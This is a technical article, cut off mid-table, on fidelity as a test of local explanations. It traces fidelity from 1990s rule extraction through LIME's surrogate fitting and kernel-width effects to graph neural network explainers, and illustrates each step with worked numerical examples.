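# Fidelity as a test of local explanations, and its limits for graph models

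## Local explanations and graph neural networks

A classifier is a model that takes an input and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A local explanation is an account of which parts of one input led the model to its output. Fidelity is a score for such explanations. To measure it, an evaluator changes the input, runs the model again, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The idea became standard with LIME, a 2016 method that fits a simple model around one prediction. Researchers later applied it to graph neural networks (GNNs), which take as input a graph, meaning a set of things and the connections between them. Applying fidelity to graphs is not straightforward, mostly because a connection is either present or absent, and removing one can change more than the connection itself.

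### Explaining one prediction

A neural network classifier ends with one raw number per class, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The probability is useful for testing explanations because it can change when the predicted class doesn't. If an evaluator changes part of the input and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.60, the predicted class stays the same, but the change clearly affected the model's output. There is no guarantee that 88% of such inputs belong to the likelier class, but that hardly matters for this purpose.

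Local explanations concern one input at a time. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, call them instance-level and distinguish them from model-level explanations, which describe the patterns that generally lead a model to predict a class.

An explanation can look right and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation or, in practice, how well it agrees with an answer that somebody has annotated in advance. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model arrived at its output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. They argue that a plausible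 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. An implausible one would at least make the judge cautious.

They also invent a system to show how much the two can differ. It highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

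This rules out some obvious ways of testing faithfulness. Asking people whether an explanation seems right doesn't work, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Comparing it with a human-provided correct answer also fails, because a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction should identify what caused the mistake, while the annotated answer describes what *should* have mattered. One remaining option is to intervene, as in what Jacovi and Goldberg call erasure. The evaluator deletes the parts that the explanation ranks as most relevant and expects the model's decision to change, or deletes the least relevant parts and expects it to stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will pass such tests on every input, because an explanation simplifies the model, and they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than give a yes or no.

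Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, describe the ideal for graphs as an explanation that highlights all and only the input elements that are truly relevant to the prediction. They note that the field tacitly assumes such a set of elements exists.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Each node usually also has a list of numbers, called its features. Nitrobenzene, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms with five hydrogens and one nitro group (a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens). As a graph, it has 14 nodes, one per atom, and 14 edges, one per bond. A node's features might record only its element. The adjacency matrix, a table of zeros and ones, records which pairs of atoms share a bond.

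In node classification, a model labels each node in a graph, for example by assigning a subject to each paper in a citation network. In graph classification, it assigns one label to the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

Most GNNs compute their answer by message passing, a scheme that *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out as a common framework for several earlier models. Every node starts with a vector holding its features. In one round, each node receives a message from every neighbour, combines the messages into one vector, and uses the result to update its own. In symbols, for a node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$ at layer $\ell$:

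$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \text{update}\Big(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \text{aggregate}\big(\{h_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

The update is a learned function. The aggregation must give the same result regardless of the order of the neighbours, but designs differ in whether they keep count of neighbours with identical vectors. In nitrobenzene, the nitrogen receives messages from one carbon and two oxygens, so after one round its vector carries information about all three. After a second round, the vector of the neighbouring carbon also carries information about the oxygens, although that carbon is not bonded to them.

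In a graph neural network with $k$ layers, each node's final vector can depend on information from up to $k$ steps away. For node classification, this vector goes through one more layer and the softmax, so anything further away has no influence on the prediction. For graph classification, a readout function first pools the final vectors of all the nodes, for instance by summing them, so the whole graph can affect the prediction.

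GNNs aggregate messages in different ways, and the choice strongly affects what happens when an edge is removed. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) write the common designs in one form, in which each incoming message is multiplied by a coefficient $c_{uv}$ and the results are summed.

With plain sum aggregation, every message has a coefficient of 1. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard example, the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which is designed to tell apart as many graphs as message passing can. A sum preserves how many neighbours of each kind a node has, whereas an average preserves only the proportions, so averaging makes a node with one carbon and one oxygen neighbour look the same as a node with two of each. Removing a bond from a GIN's input removes one term from the sum at each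 end and leaves the coefficients of the other messages at 1.

Degree normalisation works differently. In the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, every node also gets an edge to itself, and the coefficient is

$$c_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}}$$

where $\tilde d$ is a node's degree, its number of edges, counting the one to itself. This keeps well-connected nodes from swamping the rest. It also ties the edges together. The nitrogen in nitrobenzene has $\tilde d = 4$ and each oxygen has $\tilde d = 2$, so an oxygen's message arrives with weight $1/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.35. Delete one of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds and the nitrogen's degree drops to 3. The message from the *other* oxygen now has weight $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41, and the carbon's message rises from 0.25 to 0.29. Nobody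 touched those bonds.

Attention has the same side effect through a different mechanism. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the graph attention network (GAT), in which a small learned function scores each neighbour from the features of both nodes, and a softmax over the neighbourhood turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Suppose the nitrogen's weights are 0.4 for the carbon and 0.2 each for the two oxygens and the nitrogen itself. If one oxygen is removed and the other scores stay the same, the remaining weights become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

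### What an explainer returns

Methods that explain GNNs mostly return either a score for each edge, higher for edges that matter more, or a subgraph. An array of edge scores is called an edge mask, which is soft if the values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and hard if they can only be 0 or 1. SubgraphX is a method that returns a subgraph directly, by searching through connected pieces of the input. Edge scores can also be turned into a subgraph by keeping only the edges above a threshold or the few with the highest scores. Either way, the input splits into the explanation subgraph, which is the nodes and edges that the explanation marks as important, and the complement, which is everything else. For nitrobenzene, the explanation subgraph might be the nitro group, with the ring and its hydrogens as the complement.

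Explanations have to be judged by size as well as fidelity. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, points out that the whole input is also a faithful explanation, but the user learns nothing from it. Searching for the best small subgraph takes a lot of computation, however, because a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ candidate subsets. An ordinary molecule with thirty edges already has more than a billion.

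GNNExplainer is the standard example of a way round this. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, presented it as the first general method for explaining any GNN, and it remains a common baseline. It leaves the trained model alone and learns a mask for one prediction at a time. The mask starts as a table $M$ of arbitrary numbers, which a sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes into the range 0 to 1. Multiplying the adjacency matrix $A$ by these values, entry by entry, gives a graph with fractional edges, and gradient descent then adjusts $M$ to minimise

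$$-\log P\big(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big)$$

where $y$ is the class the model originally predicted and $X$ holds the node features. In words, it looks for a weakened graph on which the model still gives its original answer with high probability. Keeping every edge would do nicely, so the method adds a penalty on the total size of the mask, plus another term that pushes its values towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the weak edges. The method can learn a similar mask over node features. Yuan and colleagues object that the values never quite reach 0 or 1, and that a half-present edge may bring in information the original graph did not contain; where exactly the fraction enters the model's computation also turns out to matter.

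A year later, *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which replaces the separate optimisation for each prediction with a single network. This network learns to predict edge scores across many graphs and can then explain new ones without further optimisation.

A list of edge scores cannot show that edges matter in combination, however well the scores are optimised. Ying and colleagues note that an edge sometimes matters only because another path forms a ring with it. The edge and the path are then informative together but perhaps not separately.

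### Molecules and planted motifs

Researchers repeatedly use a few test datasets where they think they know the right explanation. The best known is MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Two different collections go by that name. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) describes the original, from 1991, as 188 aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds. Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on a "MUTAG" with 4,337 molecules, which is the size of a later dataset properly called Mutagenicity. *MAGE* (2024) traces Mutagenicity to work published in 2005. Recent papers, including *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) and the study by Di Mauro and colleagues, list the two separately.

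Researchers use chemical knowledge to judge explanations for these molecules. Ying and colleagues count it as a success when GNNExplainer marks a carbon ring, an NO₂ group or an NH₂ group, all of which they describe as known to be mutagenic. Luo and colleagues illustrate their method with NO₂ alone. But the molecules in the 188-molecule set are all nitro compounds, which by definition contain an NO₂ group, so the presence of one cannot separate the mutagenic molecules from the others. The number or position of the NO₂ groups could, and so could the rings, since the chemists who assembled the set found that three or more fused rings went with higher mutagenicity. An explanation that highlights an NO₂ group may therefore agree with chemical knowledge even if the model did not rely on that group.

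Synthetic graphs are meant to avoid this by letting the builder decide what determines the label. The builder generates a random base graph and attaches a motif, a small fixed pattern that determines the label. In BA-Shapes, from the GNNExplainer paper, the builder attaches 80 five-node "houses", each a square with a triangle for a roof, to a 300-node base and adds some random edges as noise. The task is to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. Tree-Cycles similarly attaches six-node rings to a binary tree. BA-2Motifs, from Luo and colleagues, is a graph classification task with 1,000 graphs, each containing either a house or a five-node ring.

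The motif determines the label, but the model may have learned a shortcut. In BA-2Motifs, a house is a five-node ring with one extra edge across it, so a model could in principle classify the graphs by that edge alone. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) tested what a trained three-layer GCN needed on BA-Shapes. For nodes at the shoulder of a house, the model predicted correctly in nearly all cases, and with about equal certainty, whether it was given the full house, only the square or only the triangle. An explainer that returned only the triangle might describe this model accurately, yet it would score lower for missing half the house. Agreement with a planted motif therefore measures plausibility, although many papers report it simply as accuracy. Evaluators still use it as a reference, and *GInX-Eval* (2023) treats the ground-truth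 explanations of its datasets as another explainer to compare the rest against.

The same BA-Shapes experiments show how much the two properties can differ in practice. For nodes at the top of a house, GNNExplainer's edge scores reached 0.98 out of 1 on the usual measure of agreement with the motif (the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a motif edge outranks an edge outside the motif). Himmelhuber and colleagues think this measure overstates the method's accuracy, since edges outside the motif vastly outnumber those inside, and a stricter measure gave 0.69. They then kept only the six highest-scoring edges and ran the model on those. The predicted class changed for 66% of the top nodes and 19% of nodes across the whole dataset. Perhaps the explanations left out something the model needed, or perhaps a graph of only six edges is so unusual an input that the model's prediction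 means little. Either way, comparison with the planted house could not have revealed the problem, because it never runs the model on a changed graph. Fidelity directly tests whether the model does what the explanation implies when someone changes the features of an input.

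## How LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

In the 1990s, fidelity meant agreement between a neural network and a surrogate model, which is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. This original meaning did not involve removing parts of an input. LIME applies the same idea to the area around a single input. Because it explores that area by removing parts of the input, it connects the older meaning of fidelity to the one graph researchers use.

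### Imitating a whole network

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used "fidelity" for the ability of a set of rules to mimic the network behind them. They trained networks on short stretches of DNA and turned each network into rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". One task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The rules gave the same answer as the network on 93% of the training examples, but they agreed with it 95% of the time when it was right and only 31% of the time when it was wrong. The overall figure hides this difference, which matters because people often want an explanation when a model has made a mistake.

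Towell and Shavlik's method inspected the connection weights inside the network. Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994) instead treated rule extraction as a learning problem in which the algorithm can query the network on any input. Their *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* then presented Trepan, which builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a class. Trepan generates inputs by drawing random feature values, labels them with the network, and considers at least 1,000 labelled examples before choosing each question. It doesn't use the network's internal workings, so it could imitate other kinds of model just as well.

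They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same class, and distinguished it from accuracy, the percentage on which the tree is correct. On a heart-disease dataset, the tree agreed with the network 94.1% of the time, although the network was right only 84.5% of the time. The two measures can even conflict, because a tree that corrects one of the network's mistakes gains accuracy but loses fidelity. On a dataset of promoters, DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene, the tree was right on 87.6% of the examples and the network on 90.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7%. With only two classes, these figures imply that the tree corrected the network on roughly 6% of the examples and introduced new errors on roughly 9%.

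By the mid-1990s, fidelity was a standard criterion. A 1995 framework by Andrews and colleagues made it one of four criteria for judging extracted rules, and *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* counts that framework among the most influential proposals of the period. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, also distinguished "local" from "global" methods, but "local" then referred to methods that extracted rules for each unit of the network separately. The combined rules still had to describe the network's behaviour on every input.

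### Agreement near one input

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explain individual predictions rather than the whole model. They argue that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model, but that it must at least be locally faithful, meaning that it matches how the model behaves near the input in question. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), is "model-agnostic" because, like Trepan, it needs only the model's outputs. It quickly became a standard method, and in *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited it by January 2025.

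Local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because a feature can matter a lot for one input and very little elsewhere, or the reverse. In the companion paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used LIME to explain why a neural network classified the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. The explanation gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", because the positive prediction depended on the two words together. That is reasonable for this sentence, but it would presumably be a very poor account of how the network treats "bad" in general.

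Ribeiro and colleagues also state that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true if the surrogate matches the model everywhere, but high average agreement does not guarantee local fidelity. The splice-junction rules matched their network on 93% of examples, yet they would have misled anyone who used them to understand most of the network's mistakes.

### The algorithm

LIME first describes the input $x$ as a set of parts that people can recognise. These are the distinct words of a text, or the superpixels of an image (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). The description $x'$ is a list with a 1 for every part, because the original input contains all of them. The model may use different features, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), but LIME's explanation refers only to the parts in $x'$.

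LIME then creates variations of the input by changing some of the ones to zeros. Each variation $z'$ is a list of zeros and ones, which LIME converts back into an input $z$ that the model can read. For an image, it greys out the patches that have a zero. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the default procedure for text. LIME picks a number between one and the number of distinct words, with every number equally likely, then chooses that many distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. It does this 5,000 times. Many of the resulting texts are therefore missing most of their words.

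For each variation, LIME runs the model and records $f(z)$, the probability of the class that the user wants explained. It also gives each variation a weight that falls with distance from the original:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance, usually cosine distance for text (which depends on the angle between two vectors) and straight-line distance for images. The kernel width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and changing it can change the explanation. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau show that the weight depends only on the share of distinct words that are missing. With the default width, the weight is about 0.98 when a tenth of the words are missing, 0.50 when half are missing, and 0.02 when nine tenths are missing.

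The surrogate $g$ is usually linear, so it adds up one coefficient for each part that is present, plus an intercept. LIME chooses the coefficients to make the surrogate's output close to the model's, with more emphasis on the variations nearest the original:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

Ribeiro and colleagues call $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how *unfaithful* the surrogate is. A surrogate with hundreds of coefficients might have a low loss but be useless to a reader, so they add a complexity term $\Omega(g)$. The explanation is the surrogate with the smallest $\mathcal{L} + \Omega(g)$. In their experiments, $\Omega$ is zero for a surrogate with at most $K$ nonzero coefficients and infinite for any other. Finding the best $K$ parts exactly would take too much computation, so LIME approximates the answer by choosing $K$ parts with the lasso, a form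 of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitting their coefficients by least squares.

The user sees the parts and their coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. None of these words is related to religion, so the explanation is implausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it is useful because it shows what the classifier had learned.

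Later papers often report LIME's fidelity as $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the model's average output. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than the average. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), for example, computes $R^2$ on the variations around each test input and averages the results. As in the 1990s, fidelity here means agreement between two models, but each score now measures that agreement on altered copies of a single input.

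### A model that needs two words

Suppose a text contains two words, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise. There are four possible variations. If all four have equal weight, the best linear surrogate is easy to find. Without the first word, the model's average output is 0.1. With the first word, it is 0.5, because the second word is present in half of those cases. The coefficient of the first word is therefore 0.4, and by symmetry so is the coefficient of the second. The overall average output is 0.3, which makes the intercept $-0.1$:

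$$g(z') = -0.1 + 0.4z'_1 + 0.4z'_2$$

| First word | Second word | Model | Surrogate | Residual (model minus surrogate) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| absent | absent | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| present | absent | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| absent | present | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| present | present | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2 |

The squared residuals add up to 0.16, and the squared differences between the model's outputs and their average add up to 0.48, so

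$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.16}{0.48} = \frac{2}{3}$$

No other choice of coefficients would fit better. A linear surrogate has to give a word the same effect whether or not the other word is present, but in this model the effect depends on the other word. The surrogate predicts that deleting one word lowers the output by 0.4, when it actually falls by 0.8. It correctly predicts a drop of 0.8 for deleting both words. It also predicts an impossible probability of $-0.1$ for the empty text, which the fitting procedure does not prevent. Limiting the explanation to one word ($K=1$) would halve $R^2$ to 1/3.

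For a different model that gives 0.9 if *either* word is present and 0.1 if both are missing, the same calculation again gives coefficients of 0.4 and 0.4 and an $R^2$ of 2/3. Only the intercept changes, from $-0.1$ to 0.3. A user can't tell from the two coefficients whether the model requires both words or just one, even though deleting a single word changes the first model's prediction but not the second's.

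The result is not peculiar to a two-word text. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of variations grows. In a long text with a very wide kernel, their formulas imply that if a model's output jumps when $p$ particular words are all present, each of those words gets a coefficient of about

$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

times the size of the jump, while every other word gets a coefficient close to zero. For two words that is half the jump, or 0.4 in the example above. For five words it is a seventh each, so the coefficients of the five words add up to only about 70% of the jump. LIME picks out the right words in both cases, but the coefficients are a poor guide to what would happen if somebody deleted just one of them.

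### Testing LIME against known features

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. To know the correct answer in advance, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one input. They used two datasets of 2,000 product reviews each, one of books and one of DVDs, and split each into 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing. For each test review, they calculated recall, the fraction of the words used by the classifier that also appeared in LIME's explanation. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both types of classifier on both datasets.

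This test measures faithfulness because its correct answers come from the model itself, which is not true of a comparison with a planted motif. But it works only for models simple enough to understand without LIME.

One alternative in the experiment was a greedy procedure that repeatedly removed the word that contributed most to the predicted class, until the prediction changed or it had removed ten words. It did much worse than LIME on decision trees because, as Ribeiro and colleagues explain, changing a single feature often has no effect on a tree's prediction. For example, a tree might call a review positive if it contains either "superb" or "excellent". When a review contains both, removing only one changes nothing, so the greedy procedure has no basis for choosing either. LIME removes several words at once, so some of its variations of the review lack both words. The model's output drops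 on those variations, which gives both words positive coefficients.

The greedy procedure would have a different problem with a tree that requires both words for its prediction. Removing the first word would change the prediction, so the procedure would stop before listing the second.

Mardaoui and Garreau provide some theoretical support for LIME's good recall on trees. They considered a tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With a wide kernel and a long review containing all three words, their formulas give a coefficient of about 0.7 for "food" and about 0.2 for each of the other two. They also ran LIME with its default settings 100 times on a restaurant review, and the results matched the coefficients their theory predicted for those settings.

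However, recall and loss measure different things. In both versions of the two-word example, an explanation that lists the two words has perfect recall, but its $R^2$ is only 2/3. Recall also doesn't fall when an explanation includes irrelevant words. The explanations could contain up to ten words, so if a tree used four words for a review, an explanation could list those four plus six that the tree never checked and still score 100%. The loss can be tiny when the model's output barely changes across the variations, whichever words the surrogate includes.

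In another experiment, which is closer to how graph researchers now use fidelity, Ribeiro et al. randomly marked a quarter of the features as untrustworthy and removed them from each review to see whether the classifier's prediction changed. They then tested whether LIME could predict this result by removing the same features from the surrogate and checking whether the surrogate's prediction changed. LIME did better than every alternative on both datasets and all four types of classifier. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the greedy and random procedures list features without estimating how much each contributes. For these procedures, the simulated user distrusted a prediction whenever the list contained any untrustworthy feature.

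*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) tested several explanation methods, including LIME, on models where the true contributions of features were known. Every method's errors grew as the models had more features and more interactions between them.

### What the surrogate cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits of their approach. The first is that the parts used in an explanation may be unable to represent what the model responds to. Suppose a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tint is spread over the whole image, so an explanation made of individual superpixels cannot express it. The fidelity score might not reveal this problem. If the probability of "retro" fell steadily as more of the image turned grey, a linear surrogate with similar coefficients for every superpixel could match the model closely. The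 user would then see a high fidelity score and an explanation that leaves out the tint.

The second limit is that a model may not be close to linear even near the input, as the two-word example shows. A fidelity score does help here. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the surrogate's faithfulness on the variations and showing it to the user, or using it to choose between types of surrogate. A small decision tree would match either two-word model perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a tree-based one. Tree-based explanations take more effort to read than a short list of coefficients. Knab and colleagues still list fidelity among LIME's main problems, and trace the problem to poor sampling, overly simple surrogates and unsuitable choices of parts.

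In 2016, LIME already treated words and superpixels as either present or absent, so graphs are not especially hard to explain just because their edges work the same way. LIME does something similar for tables of numbers. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes how the default version replaces a numerical feature with an indicator of whether its value lies in a certain range, such as between 1.5 and 7.8.

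Removing words can also have side effects in text classifiers. Many use TF-IDF, which gives a word a higher value if it is frequent in the text and rare in other texts, and then rescales all the values so that their squares add up to one. If a text has three words with equal values, each value is about 0.58. Deleting one raises the other two to about 0.71, much as deleting a bond in a GCN changes the coefficients of the remaining bonds. Mardaoui and Garreau estimate that, for a linear model using TF-IDF, this rescaling makes LIME's coefficient for a word about 1.36 times the word's contribution to the original prediction.

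An edge, unlike a word in such a classifier, also carries information between other parts of the input. Deleting the carbon-nitrogen bond in nitrobenzene leaves both oxygen atoms in the graph, but their messages can no longer reach the ring.

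## How the choice of neighbourhood changes the verdict

Whether a surrogate is faithful near an input depends on what counts as near. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) makes this choice explicit by defining a surrogate's fidelity error as its expected error over a chosen distribution of inputs, with one parameter controlling how tightly those inputs cluster around the instance. If the distribution covers the whole input space evenly, the score measures global agreement, much as fidelity scores did in the 1990s. If all the probability is on the instance, any surrogate that matches the model's output for that one input scores perfectly, whatever its coefficients. Useful neighbourhoods lie between these extremes, but two people who choose different ones can reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

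### Agreement within a radius

LIME's sampling procedure and kernel width together define its neighbourhood. If a researcher computes $R^2$ on the same weighted variations, a surrogate fitted to the wrong region also gets tested on the wrong region. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, avoided this by choosing the test region separately. They place a ball $V_x$ around the instance $x$, draw points uniformly inside it, and compare the classifier $b$ with the surrogate $s_x$ on those points:

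$$\text{LocalFid}(x, s_x) = \text{Acc}_{x_i \in V_x}\big(b(x_i),\, s_x(x_i)\big)$$

Acc can be any accuracy measure, and they use the area under the ROC curve. They express the radius as a percentage of the distance from $x$ to the furthest instance in the dataset. Because the ball is not used to fit the surrogate, they can test the same surrogate at many radii.

They tested this on "half-moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, using a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) as the classifier. The forest's boundary bends around the crescents. LIME produced similar, shallow lines for all three instances they examined, but the boundary near those instances was much closer to vertical. LIME's surrogates also agreed with the forest less in small balls around the instances than in large ones, whereas a local explanation should agree more in the small balls.

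Laugel and colleagues blame the sampling. For numerical data, LIME drew its variations from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, regardless of where $x$ was, and used the kernel to give nearby ones more weight. A narrower kernel, tuned for each dataset, raised LIME's average score on half-moons from 0.89 to 0.96. It helped much less on four real datasets, where they used a radius of 5%. The score rose from 0.67 to 0.70 on credit-card defaults and fell from 0.85 to 0.83 on tennis matches.

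Their own method searches outward from $x$ until it finds a point that the classifier puts in a different class, then samples around that point instead of $x$. It scored 0.85 on the credit data and 0.98 on the tennis data. All the methods were tested on the same region, so the comparison is fair. But the new surrogate describes the nearest place where the prediction changes, which may be some distance from $x$. The score also needs a ball large enough to reach the boundary, because in a smaller one the classifier gives every point the same class and the surrogate has nothing to distinguish.

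### When the kernel width goes to zero

Narrowing the kernel should improve a linear surrogate's fit, because a smooth function is closer to linear over a smaller region. *OptiLIME* (2020) makes this argument and reports the expected trade-off, with a wider kernel lowering $R^2$ but making repeated runs of LIME agree more.

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that LIME can fail when the kernel is too narrow. When they explained a random forest that classified wines, every coefficient was zero at a width of $\sigma = 0.1$. Changing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 also changed the ranking of the features. The zeros appeared because LIME generates its variations without taking $\sigma$ into account, and the kernel only reweights them. At $\sigma = 0.1$, nearly all the weight fell on the original instance, so LIME could fit that single point with a constant.

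More sampling could help with the wines, because their features were numerical and closer variations were possible. With on/off features, the nearest other input is always one whole feature away. If $D$ is the number of features removed, the kernel $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ gives these weights:

| Features removed | Weight at σ = 1 | Weight at σ = 0.25 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | about 10⁻⁷ |
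| 2 | 0.018 | about 10⁻²⁸ |

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) give 0.25 as LIME's default width for images. They also point out that LIME switches each superpixel on or off at random, so with 20 superpixels, the chance that a variation has at most one missing is about 2 in 100,000. Most samples therefore don't contain even the neighbours with one superpixel missing, whose weight is $10^{-7}$.

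Tiny weights do harm because LIME's software adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the loss. Without this penalty, only the ratios of the weights would matter. Take the text from the previous section, where the model gives 0.9 if both words are present and 0.1 otherwise. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a constant surrogate has a weighted error of about $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$. A coefficient of 0.8 for each word would remove nearly all of this error, but a penalty of strength one would add 1.28 to the loss, so the best fit has coefficients close to zero. On ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues found that LIME's $R^2$ was also close to zero at this width. The explanations also changed with the random seed. Even with more than 2,000 samples, only about 40% of the superpixels that appeared in either of two runs' top 20 appeared in both.

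These weights apply when distance is the number of missing features. Under LIME's defaults for text, which use cosine distance, removing a tenth of the words barely lowers a variation's weight. Readers therefore learn little about locality from a kernel width unless they also know the distance measure. There is also no obvious way to choose the right width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) finds that small changes to the width can substantially alter LIME's coefficients on a German credit dataset, and notes that in practice nobody knows the true local importance of the features.

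Without the penalty, and with every variation included, a narrow kernel gives a sensible estimate of the effect of deleting a single word. In the two-word example, equal weights gave coefficients of 0.4 and 0.4. At $\sigma = 1$ both are about 0.75, and as $\sigma$ approaches zero both approach 0.8, which is exactly how much the output falls when one word is deleted. The surrogate then gets single deletions right, but it predicts a "probability" of $-0.7$ for the empty text.

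The narrow kernel also distinguishes two models that equal weighting could not tell apart. For the model that needs *either* word, both coefficients approach zero, because deleting one word changes nothing. These coefficients are correct for single deletions, but a user could easily conclude that neither word matters, even though deleting both lowers the output by 0.8.

Continuous features allow much smaller steps. S-LIME, which Gaudel and colleagues propose, fades superpixels partway towards black instead of removing them, and draws its variations from a region whose size depends on $\sigma$. As this region shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in each feature. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, S-LIME's average $R^2$ for one image classifier was 0.84, compared with 0.55 for LIME. Each method used the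 width that gave it the best average score, so part of the difference may come from S-LIME being tested on an easier region. A more convincing test used a logistic regression trained on criminal-justice data, where the features that the model used were known. S-LIME recovered all of them, while LIME recovered 52% on average.

A decision tree's output is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't help. Even for a smooth model, one width $\sigma$ may not suit every input. For a neural network that classified stars by their changing brightness, the best values of $\sigma$ for three inputs were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

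Gaudel and colleagues also say that their method can't be defined for text, since a word is either there or not. The same is true of an edge, so the smallest deletion from the edges of nitrobenzene is one of its 14 bonds, unless we allow fractional edges as GNNExplainer does.

### Infidelity

LIME's loss compares the surrogate's outputs with the model's. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, instead compare *changes* in output. This lets them score any list of feature importances, including one that didn't come from a surrogate. If $\phi$ is the list, $f$ the model and $I$ the amount subtracted from the input, then

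$$\text{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu_I}\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The term $I^\top\phi$ is the drop in output that the explanation predicts, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them, so lower is better. The evaluator has to choose the distribution $\mu_I$, which determines what changes are tested and how often each occurs.

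In the model that needs both words, every possible deletion lowers the output by 0.8. The two sets of coefficients from above predict different drops:

| Words deleted | Actual drop | Predicted by (0.4, 0.4) | Squared gap | Predicted by (0.8, 0.8) | Squared gap |
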